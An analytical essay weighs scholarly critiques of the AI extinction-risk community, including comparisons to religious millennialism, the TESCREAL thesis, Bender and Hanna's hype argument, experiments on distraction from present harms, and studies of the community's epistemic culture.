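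Greg Epstein makes a stronger claim in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, where he calls Roko's idea and Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI, "literal" examples of formal religious belief. The description suits the church but is hard to apply to Roko's idea, a forum post that the forum's founder removed.

### Two ways of misjudging a risk

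James Hughes wanted to correct his fellow transhumanists' judgement, not expose their beliefs as a faith. His *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008) defined millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, with a redeemer who brings down the wicked and raises up the righteous. He found it in medieval France, in early Islam and among Chinese peasants, and also in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation instead of prophecy.

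In Hughes's view, people who think in this way tend to misjudge catastrophic risks and what to do about them. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists the four errors he warned against:

- *Utopian optimism*: looking forward to the benefits without giving enough thought to the dangers.
- *Apocalyptic pessimism*: treating disaster as much more likely than the evidence warrants.
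- *Fatalist passivity*: regarding the outcome as settled, so that nothing anyone does will change it.
- *Exclusive messianism*: believing that only a chosen person or group can save everyone else.

Hope and dread can therefore both distort a person's judgement, and a camp that uses the typology against the other must also apply it to itself. Hughes thought people should separate a sober assessment of the danger from its "psycho-cultural baggage" and keep the energy that millennial hopes provide. The people he was criticising gave him a platform for this argument, at a conference on global catastrophic risks and in a book that Bostrom co-edited. A recording of the conference talk survives as *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*.

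His 2012 article was harsher. He wrote that most believers in a coming singularity, whom he called Singularitarians, expected to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence while others are left behind, as in the Christian Rapture. He saw fatalism in Kurzweil's insistence that technological progress had continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. His example of messianism was the Singularity Institute, which he described as a small, almost monastic group that hoped to save humanity by building a god-like machine. He called this "magical thinking".

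Hughes was also writing about political rivals. He reports that libertarians and Singularitarians took over the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009 and pushed out the left, to which he belonged. But he had published his typology a year earlier, so the defeat cannot explain it. The charge of messianism fitted Yudkowsky's institute when he still planned to build a Friendly AI himself. It fits less well now that he and Soares want governments to ban the research, since a worldwide ban would depend on millions of people who have never heard of LessWrong.

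Hughes's typology can help people notice when their commitment no longer depends on the evidence, as with the young Yudkowsky's dedication to the singularity. But it cannot be used to estimate the risk, so anyone who calls an estimate of 50 percent too pessimistic needs some other way of knowing what the risk is.

In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports on a study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* which found that people's beliefs about the end of the world predict how they respond to climate change and AI, including whether they want to prevent a disaster or ignore it. This fits Hughes's claim that such beliefs affect what people do about a risk. But the study concerned the American public, and someone who thinks God will end the world may reason differently from an AI researcher who fears a badly trained machine.

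### Does the likeness count against the beliefs?

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, draws the conclusion that Geraci, Singler and Hughes avoid. Thelot describes six stages of a typical story about the end of the world and matches each to beliefs about AI:

| Stage | In stories about AI |
|---|---|
| A soiled world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
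| Prophecy | AI will free people from them |
| Tribulation | Jobs disappear and society is upended |
| Danger to all | A misaligned superintelligence threatens humanity |
| Rescue | A researcher solves alignment |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality |

Because of these similarities, Thelot thinks the warnings are of less concern for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

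That does not follow. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, and a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the pattern and still need diverting. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, argues that people discuss both climate change and AI through an apocalyptic script, in which a coming catastrophe appears inevitable and yet avoidable if society acts now. The script gives moral urgency to the present and justifies spending money. Anyone who dismissed warnings about AI for following this script would have to dismiss warnings about the climate too, but the evidence for global warming does not depend on how people talk about it. A reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, makes the general point that people's emotions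 have no bearing on whether a claim about existential risk is true, though they matter a great deal for getting anyone to act on it.

The likeness to religion can still make the number of believers weaker evidence. If people would find a story about the end of the world convincing whether or not it was true, their number is not evidence that it is true. An outsider should then give less weight to the fear or elation of many intelligent people in San Francisco, and more to their arguments about how AI systems acquire goals.

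Thelot's six stages also combine beliefs from different people. The soiled body, the prophecy and the utopia come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil. In the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares warn of, the story ends at the fourth stage, and no righteous few survive. They hope for a safe superintelligence one day, but they do not think a tribulation has to come first.

Thelot's essay is more persuasive on the question of who would be saved. Religious apocalypses separate the chosen from the damned, and Thelot suspects that uploading and life on other planets would go to those who could afford them. Thelot adds that face recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces more often. Who would benefit is a fair question for anyone who promises abundance for all, whether or not AI is a religion. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, likewise worries that attention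 to utopian and dystopian extremes may obscure larger facts about the technology.

The longer-established scholars are more careful about judging whether the beliefs are true. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the promises mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what governments and companies fund. In *Religion among Robots* he leaves open whether artificial general intelligence will arrive, writing "if/when", and asks how the study of religion could help people to accept such machines into society. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the religious imagery in two long conversations with a chatbot from an "ontologically neutral" perspective, which leaves open whether the chatbot is conscious. Singler has written that she objects to AI's harm to the environment, its exploitation of low-paid workers and its use of authors'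 work without consent, objections that belong to neither camp.

### What the believers say

Hughes writes that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a Wikipedia list of differences between the singularity and the Rapture, which he presumes a Singularitarian wrote. According to the list, the singularity is a natural event that humans cause, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders have no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence.

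Some of these differences hold up better than others. The extinction-risk camp clearly thinks the outcome depends on human action, or it would not campaign. Kurzweil comes close to denying this. Insiders would have an advantage if uploading were expensive. Roko did describe revenge on unbelievers, though Yudkowsky rejected the idea. Members' denials are weak evidence in any case, because Singler claims that people repeat religious patterns without noticing. But this also makes her claim hard to refute, since she can count both agreement and denial in its favour.

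Not everyone denies the comparison with religion. Kurzweil put a joking picture of himself as a street prophet of the End Times in *The Singularity Is Near*. The Mormon Transhumanist Association expects technology to help fulfil Mormon prophecies of resurrection and immortality, and Cannon has translated Hughes's four warnings into Mormon terms. Such people are a minority. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, two-thirds of members called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular.

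### Forecasts and prophecies

A forecast about technology can turn out to be wrong. CDAMM records that in 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence most likely within thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. No machine had surpassed people in general by 2023, and 2030 has yet to come. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match the brain's processing power by 2019, leaving no clear distinction between humans and machines. Whether the hardware arrived on time depends on which estimate of the brain's power one accepts, but the distinction was still clear in 2019. Kurzweil still expected the singularity in 2045.

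Religious prophets have also named dates and been wrong. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted ends of the world, and Singler recalls the Millerites, a nineteenth-century American movement that split and partly collapsed when its prophecy failed. So a date alone does not distinguish a forecast from a prophecy. A better test is whether believers also say what should happen beforehand, and change their minds if it does not. Claims about AI often meet the first condition, since researchers can already check whether training produces the goals engineers intended. The prediction of extinction is harder to test, as the founders of Mechanize complained.

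Singler thinks that asking whether a prophecy came true misses much of its meaning, because prophets also comment on the morals of their own time. This gives anthropologists a good reason to study predictions about AI, but a government deciding whether to permit a new AI system still needs to know whether those predictions are right.

In 2012 Hughes also forecast growing violence against the people developing transhumanist technologies, mainly from apocalyptic Christians and anarchists. Anarchist groups had recently claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists and named the Singularity Institute among their targets. He was puzzled that Singularitarians who feared an AI catastrophe did little more than donate a few dollars to research, and suggested this was because such men had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near like-minded comrades. But the suspect in the 2026 petrol bomb attack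 on Sam Altman's house had written about existential risk.

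## Does talk of extinction promote the technology it warns against?

Several critics think that warnings about extinction help promote AI, but they give different reasons. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists adopted the language of safety to make their aims respectable. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the intellectual ancestry of both optimists and pessimists to eugenics. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that anyone who says AI could destroy humanity advertises it as immensely powerful, whatever the speaker intends.

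Each of these claims could be true without the others. A person can sincerely fear a technology and still attract investors to it, and a movement can have unpleasant ancestors without following any plan. The best-supported claim is that fear of superintelligence helped to create some of the companies now trying to build it. There is much less evidence that the fear was insincere, or that it sells AI to the public.

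### Safety as a strategy

Gleiberman writes that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarianism and boundless optimism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. These transhumanists began to present their goals as humanitarian, which she calls "transhumanitarianism". Some appeals promised benefits. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that it knew of no way to do more good with the same money, and in 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Other appeals asked donors to protect all future generations from extinction. Gleiberman thinks these warnings worked better, because promises of benefits still sounded like uncritical enthusiasm.

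Her most direct evidence of a strategy is a 2002 paper by James Hughes. He advised fellow transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action that would make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He expected this to win them political support against opponents he called "bio-luddites".

Gleiberman uses two borrowed concepts to explain how such a strategy could work. "Inoculation" means admitting a project's flaws before opponents can use them against it. Critics can hardly accuse Bostrom of naive optimism when he writes about extinction. People who name a danger can also present themselves as the experts on preventing it. They can then steer the discussion towards how to build superintelligence safely and away from whether to build it at all.

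The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the term "speculative ethics" for arguments that slide from "if" to "then we must". An author describes a conceivable future, says nobody can rule it out, and concludes that governments should prepare for it now. Gleiberman's example is Bostrom's remark in 2003 that there was "no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years. She objects that such arguments leave sceptics to prove that something will not happen, and draw money and attention away from less dramatic existing problems. Her objection is a good one against arguments that rest only on what is conceivable. But people insure their houses without proof that they will burn down, and whether preparation is justified depends largely on how probable the danger is. Superhuman AI within Bostrom's fifty years looks far less speculative now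 than it did in 2003.

Gleiberman also examines Open Philanthropy's grants. The foundation funded OpenAI in the name of safety, and ChatGPT then set off a race to build larger models. Also in the name of safety, it supported the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of Covariant, whose robots replace human warehouse pickers. She also lists about $8.3 million for research on ageing and almost $3 million for a laboratory that maps brains, which she regards as a first step towards digital minds. These grants show that the foundation pays for technologies transhumanists want, but they are weaker evidence that talk of AI safety is a cover. Research on ageing has little to do with AI, and Abbeel might well have started a robot company without the money.

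The chronology also fits poorly with her argument. Yudkowsky and other Extropians were already arguing about extinction in 1998, on a mailing list where nobody needed to impress officials. Hughes did not speak for Yudkowsky's institute, and later accused it of magical thinking.

Gleiberman has better evidence for her claim about what the people who gave the warnings wanted. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping humanity out. But they said this in public, which fits badly with her image of a Trojan horse, since that implies a hidden aim.

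The image suits effective altruism somewhat better. Newcomers, she writes, hear mostly about malaria nets for the distant poor. Those who become more involved are told that distance in time should matter as little as distance in space, that most people who will ever live have not been born yet, and that preventing extinction therefore does the most good. She considers the work on poverty a stepping stone to this conclusion. Yet *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, credits effective altruists with funding charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, which is a reason to doubt that the work on poverty is only a disguise.

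### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres ask how building AGI became a dominant goal in AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR web page that introduces their 2024 paper of the same name, attributes this to a set of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that intelligent life will remake itself and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

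Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle to Anglo-American eugenics. First-wave eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenicists hope to improve people with genetic engineering and other new technologies. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, attitudes such as racism and ableism survive from the older movement in the newer one.

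They trace both hope and fear to the power that the two camps ascribe to the technology. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) summarise the argument: anything powerful enough to remake human existence could also end it. On this account, the danger makes members of the bundle more determined to build AGI first.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument unrelated to eugenics. They doubt anyone can build a safe AGI because its uses are undefined, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for and what counts as an error, but nobody can specify this for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Yudkowsky could accept most of this argument, and Goertzel raised a similar difficulty when he doubted that anyone could turn "safe" into a goal precise enough for a proof.

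In Truthdig, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet square, Torres would place the two about an inch apart, and AI ethics about three feet away. Both groups want civilisation to grow and spread through space, consider stagnation dangerous, and would welcome posthuman minds. The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at or near zero, while longtermists worry about it a great deal. Torres nonetheless finds the two groups' visions of a good future almost identical. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres also traces "boosters" and "doomers" to a common origin.

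Brennan, a critic of the thesis, grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. The label TESCREAL can help a newcomer see them, much as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both believe in elections, free speech and equal laws. Brennan objects when Torres attributes the premises of a conversation to everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

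Brennan also disputes the charge that the bundle is dangerous. Torres quotes thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that people in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to an absurd conclusion. They stop at different points, and some accept the case for worrying about AI but deny that a larger, unhappier population could be better than a smaller, happier one.

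Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023. They compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and objected that it leaves out the long tradition of left-wing futurism. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" that lets people attribute the worst traits of any believer in one of the seven ideas to believers in all the others. *"The AI Con" Con* answers the charge of eugenics, which Bender and Hanna repeat, by arguing that an idea's origin is weak evidence of its merit. For example, a eugenicist founded Planned Parenthood, but few of its supporters today would consider this a reason to close it.

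The charge would be stronger if Gebru and Torres could show that the old attitudes still shape what these people do. Bostrom's racist email of 1996 is evidence about one influential man, who has apologised for it. Transhumanism does have a link to Huxley, but effective altruism grew out of Oxford philosophy and concern about global poverty, and its connection to him is much looser. The resemblance between the two camps does not depend on eugenics.

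### Bender and Hanna on hype

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna describe a forum in Washington in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the researchers, company staff and activists present for their "p(doom)" and its hopeful counterpart, "p(hope)". Their estimates of doom reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as mathematics, and call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing harm that is already happening. One example they give is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after a computer wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a thief on a surveillance video.

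Bender and Hanna argue that the warnings promote AI by making its manufacturers look powerful, "if not godlike". In their view, managers, teachers and investors then fear falling behind unless they adopt it quickly, and legislators defer to the companies as experts. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that optimists and pessimists agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable. They differ over whether it will solve all our problems or kill us, so she considers them "the same position with just a different twist at the end". The argument does not require anyone to lie, and Bender and Hanna acknowledge that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing.

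Bender also objects to calling the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics a schism. The word implies that a single community split, but the researchers who documented the harms of existing systems had never belonged to the movement that feared superintelligence. The history supports her, as does the distance between the two groups on Torres's map. Bristow and colleagues describe them as overlapping communities, which can also be true, since groups with separate origins may come to share members.

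Bender and Hanna reject alignment research partly because they think it presupposes that AI is inevitable. The review *"The AI Con" Con* replies that a government can prepare for biological weapons without believing that anyone is bound to build them. It also objects to their calling the feared machine "sentient", since a system could pursue a harmful plan without being conscious. Finally, it argues that they are inconsistent in calling AI useless while expecting it to replace writers. This last objection is weaker because, as Bender and Hanna warn, an employer may accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

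### Bans, money and company behaviour

None of these critics proposes a test, but their arguments imply different things about what people in the field should do.

| Critics | Calls for a ban | Funding | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleiberman | Rare, because the aim is to build | Safety grants pay for development | Talk of safety and keep building |
| Gebru and Torres | At most temporary, because both camps want posthumans | The same donors back both camps | Their founders share the ideologies |
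| Bender and Hanna | Rare, because both camps think AI inevitable | Warnings attract investment | Spread warnings because they profit |

MIRI's campaign for a worldwide ban is the clearest evidence against the idea that people who warn of extinction are promoting AI. Soares, whose 2018 remark Gleiberman quotes, now campaigns for governments to stop the research. Gleiberman reported in April 2023 that effective altruists considered bans misguided, partly because well-meaning researchers would obey them and malicious ones would not. That described many people fairly then and still fits those who work on safety inside the companies, but it no longer fits the people who make the most alarming predictions. Their campaign also contradicts Bender's summary, because nobody would campaign to stop something they thought was inevitable.

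The ban fits Gebru and Torres's account more easily, since Soares and Yudkowsky still hope for a safe superintelligence one day. But if racing to build AGI and trying to outlaw it are both signs of the same ideology, the label does little to predict what anyone will do. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps permanent, on AI research. On this question Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is, although Torres rejects the posthuman future that Yudkowsky wants to reach safely.

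In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine whether talk of extinction attracts investment. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings multiplied. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. However, the timing supports their explanation, since ChatGPT appeared months before the letter and the statement on extinction.

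The critics have better evidence from the years before ChatGPT. Musk funded DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn funded Anthropic, partly out of fear. Such money mattered a great deal when few ordinary investors wanted to fund AGI. Gleiberman compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead that led Americans to build more missiles. The comparison fits OpenAI, whose founders wanted a counterweight to Google. It explains less about the present, when ordinary technology funds supply most of the money, and it does not explain why Dustin Moskovitz has funded MIRI as well as Anthropic.

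The company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction did not sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which is partly what Bender and Hanna would expect. Warning of extinction without supporting a ban lets a company look both powerful and responsible. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and many others with nothing to sell also signed the 2023 statement.

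Other people with money in AI oppose such talk. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, dismissed much of it as speculation, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention it received at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Andreessen, a major investor, put existential risk on his list of enemies. If warnings of extinction were reliably good for business, these men would have reason to repeat them. They seem to expect more harm from regulation than benefit from the publicity. A company with a long lead might judge differently, because it could comply with regulation more easily than its smaller competitors.

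### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Bender and Hanna also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, which is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

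People who read headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

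The headlines made AI seem more capable of enormous effects, as Bender and Hanna would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether readers wanted to use AI products or invest in them, and reading that a technology may kill everyone might well make people less willing to do either.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a few headlines cannot show what happens to budgets and laws over several years. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The group campaigns on the present effects of AI and does not dismiss long-term risks, but it rejects making AGI the sole focus.

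Silva and Oduro looked for such a change in research. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook papers on ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

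The striking growth of safety research does not show that ethics research lost anything. The number of papers in the sample almost tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, so one field could expand without another shrinking. Part of the contrast also comes from how Silva and Oduro defined the categories. They told the models to put each paper in a single category, and they defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would nearly always count as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research.

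Their observations about company rules are harder to explain this way. Many AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangerous model abilities should trigger extra safeguards. Most cover biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, and fear of extinction is only one possible reason for the omission. Still, a company that defines safety this way can meet its own safety standard while its products treat Black users worse than others.

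### Is AI's power mostly hype?

Much of Bender and Hanna's argument depends on their low opinion of the technology. They call "AI" a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation, and Bender helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, meaning that it strings words together by probability without understanding them. In 2025 she debated whether language models understand with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who was lead author on a paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes the event.

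*"The AI Con" Con* says that Bender and Hanna's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020, and cites new mathematical proofs and the automation of much programming. According to the review, models can almost instantly complete tasks that take people hours, and are quickly getting better at longer ones. A model that finds new proofs can do far more than their description of ChatGPT as "souped-up autocomplete" suggests, whether or not it understands anything.

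Bender has a better case against the way companies sell AI. She told KQED that they excuse a product's faults with "citations to the future", promises about what later versions will do. She remarked that nobody defends a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying a later one will get 50. Sellers can exaggerate what a customer will gain from a technology this year even if the technology is very powerful.

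Recent progress therefore considerably weakens the claim that AI's power is an illusion, though it does not show that AI will escape human control. It weakens the claim that warnings promote AI less. Investors and governments have more reason to want a technology if it is as powerful as people say, and a government that believes a rival may build superintelligence first may decide to hurry. Bender and Hanna could be wrong about what the machines can do and still be right that frightening descriptions help sell them, but then "con" would be the wrong word.

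## What holds the community together, and why do its members fight?

To last thirty years, a movement needs a shared belief, but people also have to find it, learn what its members take for granted, and earn a living in it. Some scholars therefore study how the community recruits, publishes and hands out money, and how its members set themselves apart from neighbouring groups. This work explains fairly well what holds the extinction-risk camp together. It explains less well why members quarrel. The most useful ideas on that come from Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, sociologists who wrote about conflict in general.

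### How a reader becomes an insider

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors begin their 2024 study with an imagined computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about the future of AI, and decides to work on its risks. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models, spends evenings reading forum posts on how to make those models safer, and eventually notices that the community behind these decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

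Ahmed and her co-authors call AI safety an epistemic community and also describe its epistemic culture, the practices by which members decide what counts as knowledge: where they publish, whose judgement they trust, and what evidence persuades them. These practices differ between fields, so particle physicists wait for a strict statistical threshold before they announce a discovery, while historians argue from documents. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that in AI safety, producing knowledge and building the community reinforce each other. Students change careers because of a forecast of early AGI, for example, and some of them go on to make forecasts.

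Ahmed had met members of this community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. She began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to make a small, close-knit group much more powerful. Her collaborators at Princeton were Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, according to CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they first looked at who received grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, then examined four parts of the community's life: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

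The career advice comes largely from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed says it used to tell readers that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. People have found jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government through its job board. On the forums, people post research without peer review and build on one another's work quickly because they think time is short. The community also has its own donors, think tanks and polling organisations. Its pollsters can ask the public whether AI might kill everyone and pass the percentage to journalists and officials.

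Money and friendship bring in people who don't share the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to free themselves from a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant. She also kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. If many members feel this way, the community could survive the failure of some of its predictions, and a list of its doctrines would be a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

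Ahmed's sharpest complaint is that prominent members never have to say what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong. In a 2024 interview, she wondered what people who expected AGI within three to five years would say when that time was up. That period has not ended, and AI has since advanced fast enough to make their forecasts look more reasonable, but her question about what everyone stands to lose still needs an answer. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which her study appeared, said in the same interview that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much room this leaves for anyone else's ideas.

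### Is the community closed to outsiders?

The law professor Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks it is hard to dismiss the community as insular, because it has members around the world, in fields from computer science to law, and some of them would lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. But Frazier partly relies on counting philosophers, biologists and journalists who have raised similar worries without calling themselves members. Ahmed found that most people in the community came from a few subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. Frazier shows that the worry has spread widely, but the community's core could still be narrow.

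Peer review would not necessarily improve the research. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases for work on existential risk from AI and closely read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. They found many bold claims with little support, often about machines that become conscious. One paper assumes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". But the sample leaves out the forums, so it can't show whether the work there is better or worse.

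A stronger criticism is that alignment research lacks independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. With so few papers, the true share that cite independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research, so the shortage is not unique to people who fear extinction. But it matters more in their field, because a company may rely on a safety claim when deciding whether to release a system.

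Every research field has favourite journals, donors and career paths. Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately studied only one community, so they cannot show that AI safety reinforces its own beliefs more than economics or AI ethics does. People in a closed circle can also be right. In *aog's Shortform*, posted on a forum the community uses, aog argued that such a circle may even produce more original work. Members who share assumptions can develop ideas that would seem strange to outsiders.

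The same post divides the field into rival "scenes". One includes MIRI, LessWrong and PauseAI, and its members think catastrophe is very likely and want to pause or stop AI development. Another includes Anthropic, METR and the research group Redwood, and works on practical safety techniques. Max Tegmark draws a similar division, over whether to race to superintelligence. Members of both scenes read the same forums and apply to the same donors, so Ahmed and her co-authors have good reason to treat them as one epistemic community. But members of such a community can disagree about what governments should do even when they agree on how to argue.

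### Three visions of the future

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the futures that different groups want other people to believe in. Sheila Jasanoff calls such visions "sociotechnical imaginaries", and they affect what governments do. An official who thinks superintelligence is inevitable will spend money preparing for it and may never ask whether to permit it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev add a text from Timnit Gebru's DAIR institute to the ones by Marc Andreessen and MIRI. They compare the texts on what society will look like, who wins and loses, which values matter, whether AI continues earlier technical progress or breaks with it, and whether people can still change its course. The table gives the main contrasts.

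| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoped-for future | Humanity survives, and only then can life improve | Growth, abundance, perhaps life among the stars | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who matters most | All of humanity, which loses if AI is misaligned | Entrepreneurs and engineers who build things | People whom existing systems harm |
| Main values | Safety and survival | Ambition, efficiency, risk-taking | Justice, mutual care, shared control |
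| What to do | Halt AI or control it strictly, worldwide | Remove regulation | Build with communities and refuse harmful systems |

Which groups look close depends on what is being compared. MIRI and Andreessen both write about the fate of the whole species and expect AI to decide it, whereas DAIR's researchers ask which people a system serves. On policy, MIRI is nearer to DAIR, since both would stop companies from building some things they can build. Émile Torres puts accelerationists and longtermists an inch apart and AI ethics three feet away, but that comparison is of their visions of the future, and a legislator counting votes for a ban would group them differently.

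The comparison uses only one text per group, and the texts are of different kinds. MIRI's is a statement of a problem, Andreessen's a polemic, and DAIR's a research philosophy from 2022. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose an individual to represent accelerationism because it has few formal organisations. But one investor's manifesto can't show that a vision is "collectively held", as Jasanoff's definition requires. To show that, researchers would have to find out how many people share the vision and whether institutions act on it, as Ahmed and her co-authors tried to do for AI safety.

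### Setting oneself apart

People who share a vision may still want outsiders to see them as different. Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for a group's efforts to distinguish itself from others in order to gain credibility or resources. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) describes boundary work in New York, using interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors involved in AI. The interviewees contrasted their work with that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, but they drew on and profited from the same visions of AI transforming the world.

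According to *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype*, the contrast with San Francisco makes the New York scene look legitimate and gives investors and founders a moral vocabulary for deciding which ventures deserve money. It also supports a different sense of how fast things will happen, which makes people's own work feel urgent, and ties all this to a place. The New Yorkers may be right about San Francisco even though the contrast benefits them, but interviews with one side cannot settle that.

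The New York study is about hype in general, not extinction, but people in the AI dispute behave in similar ways. Accelerationists chose a name that mocks effective altruism. Anthropic's founders have distanced themselves from both OpenAI and the effective altruists who were among their first investors. A company that presents itself as careful still needs investors to believe that AI will be enormously powerful, just as its less careful competitors do. Even the people who wear effective altruist clothing but deny being effective altruists are distancing themselves from their friends.

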